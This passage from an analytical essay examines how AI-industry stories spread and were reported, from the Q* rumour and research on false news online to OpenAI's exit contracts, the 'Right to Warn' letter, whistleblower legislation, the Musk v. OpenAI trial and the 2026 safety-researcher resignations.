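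Some evidence supports the part about importance. Shibutani describes a study of a housing project where a rumour spread that a community worker trying to set up a nursery school was a communist. Of the residents with children aged one to five, 62% had heard it, compared with 28% of the others. But parents of small children may talk to each other more.

The formula also doesn't predict which rumour people will settle on or whether it will be true. Shibutani's own theory is more helpful here. He saw rumour as a form of group problem solving, in which people who lack authoritative news pool what they know and work out the most plausible explanation. This can make a report more accurate as it spreads. He cites a study of American soldiers in the South Pacific during the Second World War, which found that many reports improved because the men checked them and stopped passing them through people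 who had proved unreliable.

Some of the discussion of Q* consisted of guesses based on published research. Forum users guessed that the name combined Q-learning, a method for learning how much reward each action is likely to bring, with A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route. The Decoder collected other guesses from experts: a language model combined with planning, a second model that scores each step of a solution, and more "test-time compute", which means giving a system longer to find an answer.

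But Shibutani also found that people become less critical when they are very excited, and that bored people pass on rumours for fun without believing them. Many Q* posts seem to fit one of these descriptions. He added that denials seldom work, and that people usually test a rumour by acting on it. Hardly anyone who posted about Q* had to act on it, so they could keep believing it without consequences.

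### Does false news travel faster?

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) contains the best-known measurements of how rumours spread online. It covers about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017, each made up of a tweet making a claim and its retweets. About 3 million people tweeted the claims more than 4.5 million times. Six fact-checking organisations had judged whether the claims were true, and they agreed 95 to 98% of the time.

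Vosoughi and colleagues found that the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False claims were 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as the original author's follower count. Removing automated accounts did not change the main results. False claims also differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and drew replies expressing more surprise and disgust. The researchers did not claim that this novelty caused the retweets.

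Later researchers have qualified these results. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the cascades in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021). When they compared true and false stories that had reached the same number of people, the difference in the shape of their spread disappeared. For example, if a true and a false story each reached 100 people, nobody could tell them apart from their retweet patterns alone (Stanford News, 2021). False stories still tended to reach more people.

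Depth, the number of steps from the original tweet to the last person in a chain, is also hard to measure. Twitter's data credited every retweet to the original author, so researchers had to guess who had passed a tweet to whom. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, rebuilt more than 40,000 of the cascades under different assumptions. They compared ten ways of guessing on three measures of shape, and 122 of the 135 comparisons showed significant differences. The choice of method therefore heavily affects figures for how deep a rumour went, but not for how many people it reached.

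The choice of claims may matter even more. *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (2022) examined posts that Twitter users had fact-checked, and estimated that misleading posts got 36.62% fewer retweets than accurate ones. These users tended to check posts from accounts with many followers, while professional fact-checkers tended to check posts from less influential accounts. The finding that lies spread faster than the truth therefore applies to a particular collection of claims.

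None of this transfers directly to Q*, because a fact-checker could not have ruled on the rumour in November 2023, so it would not have entered the main 2018 sample. *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter reveals graded effects* (Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger, 2025) is a closer comparison. It examined about 2 million tweets on 123 stories to see which stories kept coming back. A model based on ambiguity was 6.6 times as likely as one based on falsehood. Ambiguous stories were those that fact-checkers had rated between true and false, which is roughly where Q* ended up. But even the best model explained less than 7% of the variation in how stories recurred.

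### Strawberry and o1

In July 2024 Reuters reported, again citing anonymous sources, that OpenAI was working on reasoning technology code-named Strawberry and previously known as Q*. On 12 September OpenAI released o1-preview, which news reports identified as the product of Strawberry.

OpenAI said that it had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering. The model did better with more training and with more time to reason. On a 2024 qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems, against 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. The researchers who had been optimistic about school maths were right, and so were the outsiders who had guessed that test-time compute was involved. OpenAI did not publish enough detail to show whether the guesses about Q-learning or A* were right.

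| Claim | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had a project called Q* that could solve some maths problems | Supported | Reuters, The Information and Altman's remark about a leak |
| Q* led to o1 | Supported, though by anonymous sources | The 2024 reports about Strawberry |
| OpenAI had reached human-level AI in 2023 | Wrong | o1, ten months later, still fell short of OpenAI's own definition |
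| The board fired Altman to stop Q* | Wrong | Sutskever's memo and testimony, and the WilmerHale review |
| Q* could break standard encryption | Almost certainly wrong | Only an anonymous letter supports it |
| Researchers wrote a warning letter | Unknown | Two sources said so, and others doubted that it existed |
| What exactly worried the staff | Unknown | Nobody has published their concerns |

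Helen Toner also denied that the board had acted to stop Q*, writing on X that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

People who followed the technical threads could have learned, months before most others, that a model may improve by spending longer on a problem and checking its steps, and that maths is a good place to look for this. Those who saw only "AGI has been achieved internally" would have been misinformed, and might then have dismissed reasoning models when the promised superintelligence failed to appear.

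The rumour taught people much less about safety. The Information had raised the good question of whether OpenAI's safeguards were ready for a more capable kind of model. To discuss it, people needed to know which dangers the company would test for and what result would stop a release. They could learn neither from "What did Ilya see?", which they repeated for ten months. OpenAI published some of this information with o1-preview, including a "medium" risk rating for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its rules allowed it to release a model rated "medium" but not one still rated "high" after safeguards.

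## 2024: resignation posts and leaked exit contracts at OpenAI

The two leaders of OpenAI's long-term safety team resigned between the Q* report of November 2023 and the release of o1 in September 2024, and one of them explained why in a thread on X. On the day of the thread, Vox revealed that OpenAI had been making departing staff promise never to criticise it. OpenAI abandoned those contracts within a week, but its reply to the thread contained no figures and few specific promises.

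### Jan Leike's thread

On 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI demonstrated its new model GPT-4o, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss the company's chief executive, announced that he was leaving. Jan Leike followed within hours with a post that read "I resigned". They had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. The team had about 20 members six months before the resignations.

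Explaining his resignation on 17 May, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, and that they had reached a breaking point. He wanted the company to spend much more of its effort on preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, resistance to deliberate attacks, alignment and the effects on society. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute", the computing power needed for its research. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", the sentence most people remember.

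The complaint about computing power was the most concrete. Alignment researchers experiment on large models, so they compete for the same chips that a company uses to train and run its products. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Lawfare describes this more broadly, as a pledge of 20% of OpenAI's computing resources. If the company's capacity doubled every year after 2023, the promised chips would make up 10% of the total in 2024 and 1.25% in 2027. Fortune reported later in May that the team had never received what it was promised.

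OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team that week, saying it was spreading the work across its research groups, and put co-founder John Schulman in charge of alignment. Lawfare argued that the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. That goes further than the evidence, since a company that has just lost both leaders of a small team might reorganise it for ordinary reasons. But outsiders can follow a named team with a public promise more easily than work scattered through a company, and after May nobody outside OpenAI could tell who was supposed to get the promised 20% of its computing power.

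Altman replied on X that Leike was right, that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and that it was committed to doing it. The next day Greg Brockman posted a longer answer signed by himself and Altman. They defended OpenAI's record on releasing models safely, said there was no proven playbook for the path to artificial general intelligence, and accepted that meeting their safety standard might delay releases. They did not say how much computing power the team had received, or dispute that it had received too little.

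### What people repeated from it

Goldman and Kahn (2024) ran under the headline *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. The phrase "shiny products" gave readers an issue frame by telling them that the dispute was about priorities. But describing the dispute as safety against products doesn't tell readers which safety work lacked support, or what support it needed, so they can only ask OpenAI to care more about safety.

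Some longer reports, including those by Lawfare and The Decoder, mentioned the shortage of computing power. The list of neglected subjects got less coverage. It was the closest thing in the thread to a programme, and each item could have prompted reporters to ask a question, such as who could steal OpenAI's models or whether anyone was monitoring them for misuse. But Leike gave them little to work with because he had not said what was wrong in any of these areas.

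Fast Company Middle East also quoted the complaint about computing power, but suggested that Leike's problems with Altman began before the firing, because Leike's name was not on the staff letter demanding Altman's return. The missing name is weak evidence for treating the dispute as personal, since Leike had written on X during that crisis that the board should resign.

Others treated the departures as a pattern. Mowshowitz listed seven safety researchers known to have left in six months, including Sutskever and Leike, in *OpenAI: Exodus*. In August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. Numbers like these are easier to check than a remark about culture, but they mix different kinds of departure. OpenAI had reportedly fired two of the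 seven, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May, which fits his account of why he left OpenAI but also meant he worked for a competitor.

### The exit contracts

Several of the people who left said almost nothing about why, and one answered "no comment". On 17 May, Piper offered an explanation in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. She had seen OpenAI's agreement for departing staff, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

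Kokotajlo had refused to sign. He left in April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence, and he expected his refusal to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the sum at nearly $2 million. Because he hadn't signed, he was free to say that the agreement existed, although he was still obliged to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret.

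Altman apologised on X the next day, in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduced. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He also wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said the company had been correcting its exit papers for about a month, and invited worried former employees to contact him.

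On 22 May Vox published a second story, based on leaked documents. One, dated 10 April 2023, set up the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity. According to Business Insider, Altman had signed it, and several of its passages gave OpenAI sweeping powers over former employees' stakes. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed other documents. In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI had given departing staff seven days to sign. X users attached a correction to Altman's apology through the site's system for adding notes to misleading posts.

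Gizmodo wrote that the documents suggested Altman did know. They make his apology hard to accept at face value, but his signature doesn't prove that he knew the terms. Chief executives sign many papers without reading them closely, though one would expect him to read those that determine who controls his employees' shares. In a later court declaration, reported by Fortune (2025), Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Anthropic, said Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. The published documents don't show whether Markov is right.

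On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit contract. Kokotajlo therefore kept his stake. OpenAI also released former employees from the ban on criticizing the company, except where it had promised not to criticize them either.

### What a departing employee stood to lose

A hypothetical researcher joins OpenAI with equity worth $2 million, which she earns in equal parts over four years. When she leaves after three years, she gives up the last $500,000, as she would at most technology companies, but she has already earned the other $1.5 million. OpenAI then asks her to sign exit papers. If she signs, she keeps the $1.5 million but may never criticise OpenAI or explain her silence. If she refuses, the company may cancel that equity.

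Suppose she thinks there is only a one in five chance that OpenAI would cancel her equity. Refusing still has an expected cost of $300,000 (0.2 × $1.5 million), and in return she gets only the freedom to publish a warning that may change nothing. Even if she kept the equity, it might be worth very little to her for years. OpenAI is a private company, so she can turn her stake into cash only when it organises a sale, and the documents allowed it to exclude her.

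The researcher might well win in court. A contract generally requires each side to give something new, and OpenAI was offering people what they already owned. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". But she would have to sue a very rich company to find out, and she would have only a week to decide.

Altman's assurance that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity matters less than it seems to, because a company has no need to carry out the threat when almost everybody signs. The example also shows why the public could learn so little from former employees' silence before May 2024.

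### Documents, money and embarrassment

Leike's thread and the exit contracts became public on the same day, but only the contracts led OpenAI to reverse course quickly and completely.

One explanation is that outsiders could check the contracts. Anyone could read the clause, look at the signature and compare the date with Altman's apology, without trusting Piper, Kokotajlo or the person who leaked the papers. OpenAI could also fix the problem simply, by deleting the clause and releasing the people who had signed. Leike's readers, by contrast, had to rely on his judgement. To check whether he was right about computing power, they would have needed to know how much his team had asked for, how much it got and what it would have done with the rest. His views on safety culture were even harder to test. He was among the people best placed to judge, but an equally experienced colleague could disagree,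 and Brockman and Altman in effect did.

The contracts were easier to check than Leike's complaint because of what they covered, not because they were written down. A leaked record of the chips assigned to each team would have made part of his complaint just as easy to check, but a document about the quality of OpenAI's safety culture would have been another opinion.

A strong rival explanation is that OpenAI gave way because of money and embarrassment. Every employee with equity had a personal reason to care about the clause, including those who thought Leike was wrong about safety. Almost all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave six months earlier, and the company could not risk frightening them about their pay. Altman also wrote that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed running openai". He apologized before Vox published the leaked papers, so their publication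 can't have caused the apology.

The leaked documents may explain what OpenAI did next. On 18 May, former employees had to approach Altman individually if they wanted help. Five days later, after the second story, OpenAI released nearly all of them in writing. The timing fits the idea that money and embarrassment made OpenAI respond quickly, and that the documents made it difficult to stop at a partial response. It doesn't prove that the documents made the difference, because lawyers may have needed the week.

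Embarrassment alone is a weaker explanation, because the thread embarrassed OpenAI too. The company responded on 28 May by setting up a safety and security committee of its board, with Altman as a member, but it did not give the figures. In August Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to spending at least 20% of its computing resources on safety "across the entire company". The original promise had been for the problem the Superalignment team was working on, whereas a company can count many other things as safety work, including the filters on its products. In the same post he confirmed that OpenAI had cancelled the exit terms. No outsider could verify the 20%, but former employees could verify the cancellation from the letters they had received.

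Cost probably matters too. Giving up the right to take people's equity cost OpenAI almost nothing if it never meant to use that right, but giving a fifth of its chips to researchers with no product to sell would have been expensive.

Anthropic provides a partial test. In July 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote on the site that Anthropic had also asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had used such terms in narrow cases. He said it recognised that they conflicted with its mission and was removing them. He wrote that Anthropic would not enforce the old agreements and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point".

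Habryka called that last remark a lie, because the agreements he knew of plainly forbade people to mention them. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic employee, confirmed that his own agreement had been "very explicit" and that the company had since released him from it. McCandlish may have been thinking of other contracts, but Nanda's was not "unclear". Critics were still citing the exchange as evidence against Anthropic's honesty more than a year later.

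These agreements came with severance pay, and nobody had published one or shown that Anthropic had threatened equity people already owned. Anthropic gave way anyway, which counts against the idea that a company will back down only if it has threatened earned money or a document has leaked. As in OpenAI's case, the claim was specific and hard to deny, since everyone who had signed was a potential witness, and the remedy was easy to carry out. Anthropic also had OpenAI's example in front of it and a reputation for being the more careful company. With only two cases, the most one can say is that checkable claims with easy remedies seem to do well. That pattern would work against complaints about testing or computing power, where the evidence stays inside the company and the remedy is harder to carry out.

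### The "Right to Warn" letter

Twelve days after OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, 13 current and former employees of AI companies called for a general rule that would let staff speak publicly about risks. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024) argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that they need not share. As long as governments do not oversee these companies effectively, they wrote, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws help little, because those laws mostly protect reports of illegal activity and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

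They asked the companies for four commitments:

- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with money a person has already earned;
- to provide an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff raise such concerns in public too, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

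The last is the most contentious, since a leak about how a model could help someone make a weapon might itself do harm. The signatories accepted that staff should disclose no more than necessary and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. They did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate.

VentureBeat noted that 11 of the letter's 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The four who still worked there all signed anonymously. Their anonymity supports the claim that they feared retaliation, but it also prevents readers from judging their expertise. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

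Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* asked the obvious question in its title. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first, but the letter described no unsafe test or model. This was partly because the letter was about procedure, and partly because the signatories were still bound to protect confidential information. OpenAI had given up only its right to stop them criticising it. Readers wanted to see evidence before supporting the letter's request, but the request was for permission to present that evidence.

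### From the letter to the law

The campaign for such protections predates the letter. Google employees spoke out in 2021 after the company dismissed the leaders of its Ethical AI team (The Markup, 2024). Ifeoma Ozoma, a former Pinterest employee, helped bring about California's Silenced No More Act, which lets workers discuss discrimination and harassment even if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement.

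In September 2024 about 120 current and former employees of leading AI companies backed SB 1047, a California safety bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The bill included protection for whistleblowers, but the governor vetoed it that month.

The clearest documented link between these events and policy is a bill in Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman in 2024 about OpenAI's non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, and in May 2025 he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. His office cites both that letter and the employees' statement of June 2024 to explain why the bill is needed. A supporter quoted in Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces "Urgently Needed" AI Whistleblower Bill* praised the "brave whistleblowers" who had published the "Right to Warn" letter. So the contracts and the "Right to Warn"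 letter gave the bill's backers their main example, though the bill might have been introduced without them.

California acted sooner with SB 53, signed in September 2025, which forbids contracts that stop staff from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, according to the National Law Review. Campaigners had asked for more, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53* cited the right to warn in urging legislators to protect people who go public after other routes fail. The San Francisco Public Press found that opponents had objected strongly to the early protections and that the final version was heavily edited.

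| Request in the letter | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|
| No ban on criticism about risks | No contract may block reports of catastrophic risk to the authorities or managers |
| An anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body | An anonymous route inside the largest companies |
| Freedom to raise concerns in public | Nothing |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information as a last resort | Nothing |

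The law also limits its protection to employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem might not qualify. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Only companies with more than $500 million in revenue that have trained a model above a set amount of computing power must offer the anonymous route. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could publicly identify only one such company, OpenAI.

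Grassley's bill would protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken a law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues, one of whom runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, support it but think it would still have left someone in Kokotajlo's position uncertain. It would let a whistleblower escape a silencing agreement after speaking but, unlike an existing rule for the financial industry, would not penalise a company merely for imposing one. It also doesn't explicitly count taking back equity as retaliation, so they propose adding a sentence that does.

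## 2025 to August 2026: court records, political attacks and a series of resignations

### The death of Suchir Balaji

Suchir Balaji, a researcher who had left OpenAI in August 2024, died that November at 26. On 14 February 2025, the San Francisco police and the city's medical examiner confirmed that he died by suicide and closed the case (Schwartz and Garfinkle, 2025, *San Francisco police officially rule OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji’s death a suicide*).

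Balaji had become known in October 2024, when he told the New York Times that OpenAI was breaking copyright law in how it gathered training data. The newspaper was suing OpenAI and had named him in court filings as one of several people with "unique and relevant documents". This made murder seem plausible to people who knew little else about the case. It gave the authorities good reason to investigate his death carefully, but it was not evidence that anyone had killed him.

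His parents did not accept the finding. On 29 December his mother, Poornima Ramarao, asked for an FBI investigation in a post on X that tagged Elon Musk, and ThePrint reports that Musk replied, "This doesn't seem like a suicide." Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI whistleblower’s death fuels ‘conspiracy theory’ boosted by Elon Musk, Tucker Carlson* (2025) traced how the murder claim then spread. In mid-January the former Fox News host Tucker Carlson interviewed Ramarao on his podcast, with a caption saying that Balaji was "likely murdered". Hours later a computer scientist with 35,000 followers wrote that OpenAI seemed to have murdered him. The next day Musk, who had 213 million followers, reposted a claim of murder from an account with a million. Within about a day, "likely murdered" had become a claim of murder, and some posts blamed OpenAI, though the authorities found nothing to support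 either claim.

Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman for part of Silicon Valley, called that week for "a full and transparent investigation". This was close to what the parents wanted. They said their son had been murdered, but they also asked to see the official records, and KQED reported that they sued the city to get them. People could support that request without believing he was murdered. Online, though, Khanna's call and Musk's reposts both seemed to confirm that something was wrong.

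Schwartz and Garfinkle link the speculation partly to the police's long silence. Missing information was probably not the main cause, because the speculation continued after the February report. The day after the report came out, Ramarao wrote on X that it was inaccurate and that the police had never obtained the building's camera footage, according to The Week's *How did Suchir Balaji die?* (2025). In September, Carlson told Altman in an interview that he thought Balaji was "definitely murdered". Altman answered that he had read as much about the case as he could and that "it looks like a suicide to me". Hours later Musk posted, "He was murdered." Lichtenberg and Roytburg (2025), in *Elon Musk escalates feud with Sam Altman by reviving baseless conspiracy theory*, point out that this contradicted the authorities' findings.

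Grieving parents have an obvious reason to keep asking questions. Musk was suing OpenAI and running a competitor, and his posts contained no new evidence. They also did not mention Balaji's complaint that OpenAI had no right to train its models on other people's work without permission.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI also gave the company a way to demand documents from groups that had criticised it. On 10 October 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, described one of these demands in a thread on X. Encode was a policy nonprofit with three full-time employees that had worked on SB 53, California's AI safety law. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) reports that Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics while legislators were still debating the bill. He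 also said OpenAI had implied that Musk was secretly funding Encode.

The Verge's *OpenAI allegedly sent police to an AI regulation advocate’s door* put the most dramatic detail in its headline. Officers often deliver legal papers in the United States, so the visit is weak evidence about whether OpenAI meant to frighten anyone. Calvin did not hand over the documents.

OpenAI referred The Verge to a post by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, who wrote that the company had wanted to understand why Encode chose to join Musk's side in the legal fight. That is a legitimate question, because a company and the court have reason to know if a competitor suing the company is also paying for a campaign against it. But it can be answered briefly. Tyler Johnston, whose watchdog group the Midas Project also received a subpoena, wrote that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would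 have replied "man I wish", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

The subpoenas asked for far more than that. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that many of them seemed to request the name of every funder a group had ever had, and all its documents and communications about OpenAI's restructuring. Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted to bury its critics in paperwork just before the attorneys general of California and Delaware decided whether to approve the restructuring. Lawyers often ask for more than they need and then bargain, so the breadth of the requests doesn't prove a plan to intimidate. But for a group with three employees, the burden of answering is much the same whatever the motive.

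The most quoted response came from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote on X that he was taking "possibly a risk to my whole career" and that "this doesn't seem great". He feared that OpenAI was becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He was speaking for himself, and he also defended OpenAI's right to take part in debates about regulation, though people shared that less widely than his remark about his career. His unease was informative because criticising the company could only hurt him there, but he didn't claim to know why the lawyers had sent the subpoenas. He was still at OpenAI the following July.

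In *OpenAI #15*, Mowshowitz called the subpoenas "paranoid lawfare", meaning the use of legal action as a weapon, and thought they were typical of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. Lehane had worked for Bill Clinton's side in the scandals of the 1990s, and Mowshowitz credited him with the phrase "vast right wing conspiracy". The similarity to Lehane's past work is weak evidence of who ordered the subpoenas.

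OpenAI suspected that one rich man was behind its critics. The next month, David Sacks made a similar charge, that billionaires had funded public distrust of AI. In both cases the argument moved from what a rule would do to who was paying its supporters. A reader could follow the whole subpoena dispute and form a sensible opinion of OpenAI's conduct without learning what SB 53 would require of an AI company.

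### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years, accused Altman and Greg Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back, and said they "stole a charity". OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "a case of sour grapes" and a tactic to slow down a competitor.

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's private records before the trial and question witnesses under oath. This process made public the depositions and texts about Altman's dismissal, as well as emails and diary entries that their writers never expected strangers to read. The texts, emails and diary entries have an advantage over a resignation post because they date from the events. Testimony has other advantages, since a witness who lies risks prosecution and the opposing lawyer can ask about whatever the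 witness left out.

Court records can still mislead, because lawyers choose which pages to show a jury, and people online choose which of those sentences to share. Diaries are especially easy to misuse. Someone who writes down a plan may be considering it, talking themselves out of it or complaining after a bad day, and a screenshot of one sentence rarely shows which. To learn whether the writer acted on the plan, a reader needs the later entries and a record of what the company did.

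The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that texts between Altman and Mira Murati became material for memes and parody songs. The jokes were about Murati's "very bad" reply, but her message that the directors did not want Altman in control of artificial general intelligence was more relevant to the main question of who should control the technology.

Semafor's *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes its technology editor's view that "everybody lost", because the embarrassing records were "feeding the angry, anti-AI masses". That may be right, but it was a journalist's impression, and many Americans distrusted AI before the trial. Some demonstrators outside the courthouse carried signs saying that the real losers were ordinary people whose lives were being upended by an industry of squabbling billionaires. Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, made a similar point more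 calmly, telling the Inquirer that for-profit corporations, rather than a government programme, were developing a hugely important technology.

On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine found, after two hours, that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* adds that the jury did not reject his argument on its merits. An appeal would depend on whether a higher court could review the jury's finding about when Musk knew of the alleged harm.

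Posts that treated the verdict as proof of Altman's honesty, or of OpenAI's loyalty to its charitable purpose, were therefore wrong. Posts that concluded OpenAI had escaped on a technicality and must be guilty were also wrong. The public learned much about how OpenAI's leaders treated each other from three weeks of testimony, but the trial ended without a ruling on whether they had betrayed the nonprofit.

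### Two resignations in one week

Mrinank Sharma announced on X on 9 February 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic, where he had led the Safeguards Research team. His post contained his letter to colleagues and drew more than a million views, according to The American Bazaar. "The world is in peril," he wrote, "and not just from AI, or bioweapons", but from many connected crises. He also wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

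The letter had four footnotes and ended with a poem, and Sharma planned to devote himself to poetry. He did not name any decision by Anthropic that he opposed. The American Bazaar took the sentence about values to mean that the company did not act on the values it professed. That is possible, but "our" could also refer to people in general. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his research, and noted that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its wider safeguards.

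Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI two days later, after two years of helping to shape how the company built and priced its models. She explained her decision in a New York Times essay, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT that week. Hitzig did not think advertising was wrong, and she accepted that it could fund access for people who can't afford a subscription. But users had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden purpose. She worried that advertising based on that record could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to detect.

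OpenAI had promised to label the ads, place them below the answers and keep them from influencing what ChatGPT says. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow those rules. But she thought that once the company depended on the revenue, it would have strong reasons to override them, as she believed Facebook had done with its early promises on privacy. This was a prediction, and she had no document showing that OpenAI planned to break these promises.

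She suggested three ways out:

- Businesses that use AI to replace paid work could pay a surcharge, which would subsidise free or cheap access for everyone else.
- OpenAI could keep the ads but give an independent board, including representatives of users, binding power over which conversations advertisers may draw on.
- A trust or cooperative could control users' data on their behalf, as a Swiss cooperative called MIDATA does with its members' health records.

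Her essay is an unusually complete issue frame, with a problem, a cause, a judgement and several remedies. Some reporters noticed the difference between the two resignations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* contrasted her "real and imminent" concern with Sharma's unnamed crisis, though it expressed doubt that anyone was listening. Sharma's letter was easier to turn into a story about its author, because it did not say what was wrong and left readers little else to discuss. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* unkindly called it one of the "wackiest" letters its readers would ever see.

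### How the resignations became a wave

Two co-founders of Musk's AI company xAI also left that week and posted friendly farewells on X. News then came out that OpenAI had fired a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, who had objected to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, and that the dismissal was unrelated to any concern she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false".

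CNN (2026) combined all of these into a "wave" of researchers and executives who were "loudly ringing the alarm bell on the way out". That description fit Hitzig well and Sharma loosely, but it did not fit the xAI founders, who had raised no alarm, or Beiermeister, who had not chosen to leave. The headline of Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) added that they were warning "The World Is in Peril", which made Sharma's words seem to come from people at both companies. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described those leaving as researchers whose job was to build safety guardrails. A reader could easily have concluded that several safety experts had seen the same danger and left because of it.

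Manthorpe (2026), in *Do the latest AI resignations actually mean the world is in 'peril'?*, checked the reasons and found that the departures had "little in common". Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher he interviewed, thought the wave was partly an illusion. As AI becomes more important, journalists report departures they would once have ignored, so people notice more clusters. A company with 5,000 employees that loses a tenth of them each year loses about ten people a week, and some of those will have misgivings. To show that something unusual had happened, a reporter would need to compare the number of safety researchers who left that month with the number who normally leave.

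Shevlin also thought that arguments over more powerful AI might really be causing more employees with concerns to leave. Tech Brew (2026) went further and saw "a bigger ethical problem" in the exits. That view is partly supported by Hitzig's fear that revenue would override rules and Beiermeister's objection to adult content, which both concern the pressure to earn money from a product used by hundreds of millions of people. But that pattern has nothing to do with human extinction, which many readers took "the world is in peril" to mean. By grouping the cases together, the coverage increased general alarm and made Hitzig's proposals harder to find.

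### The Pentagon dispute as an online story

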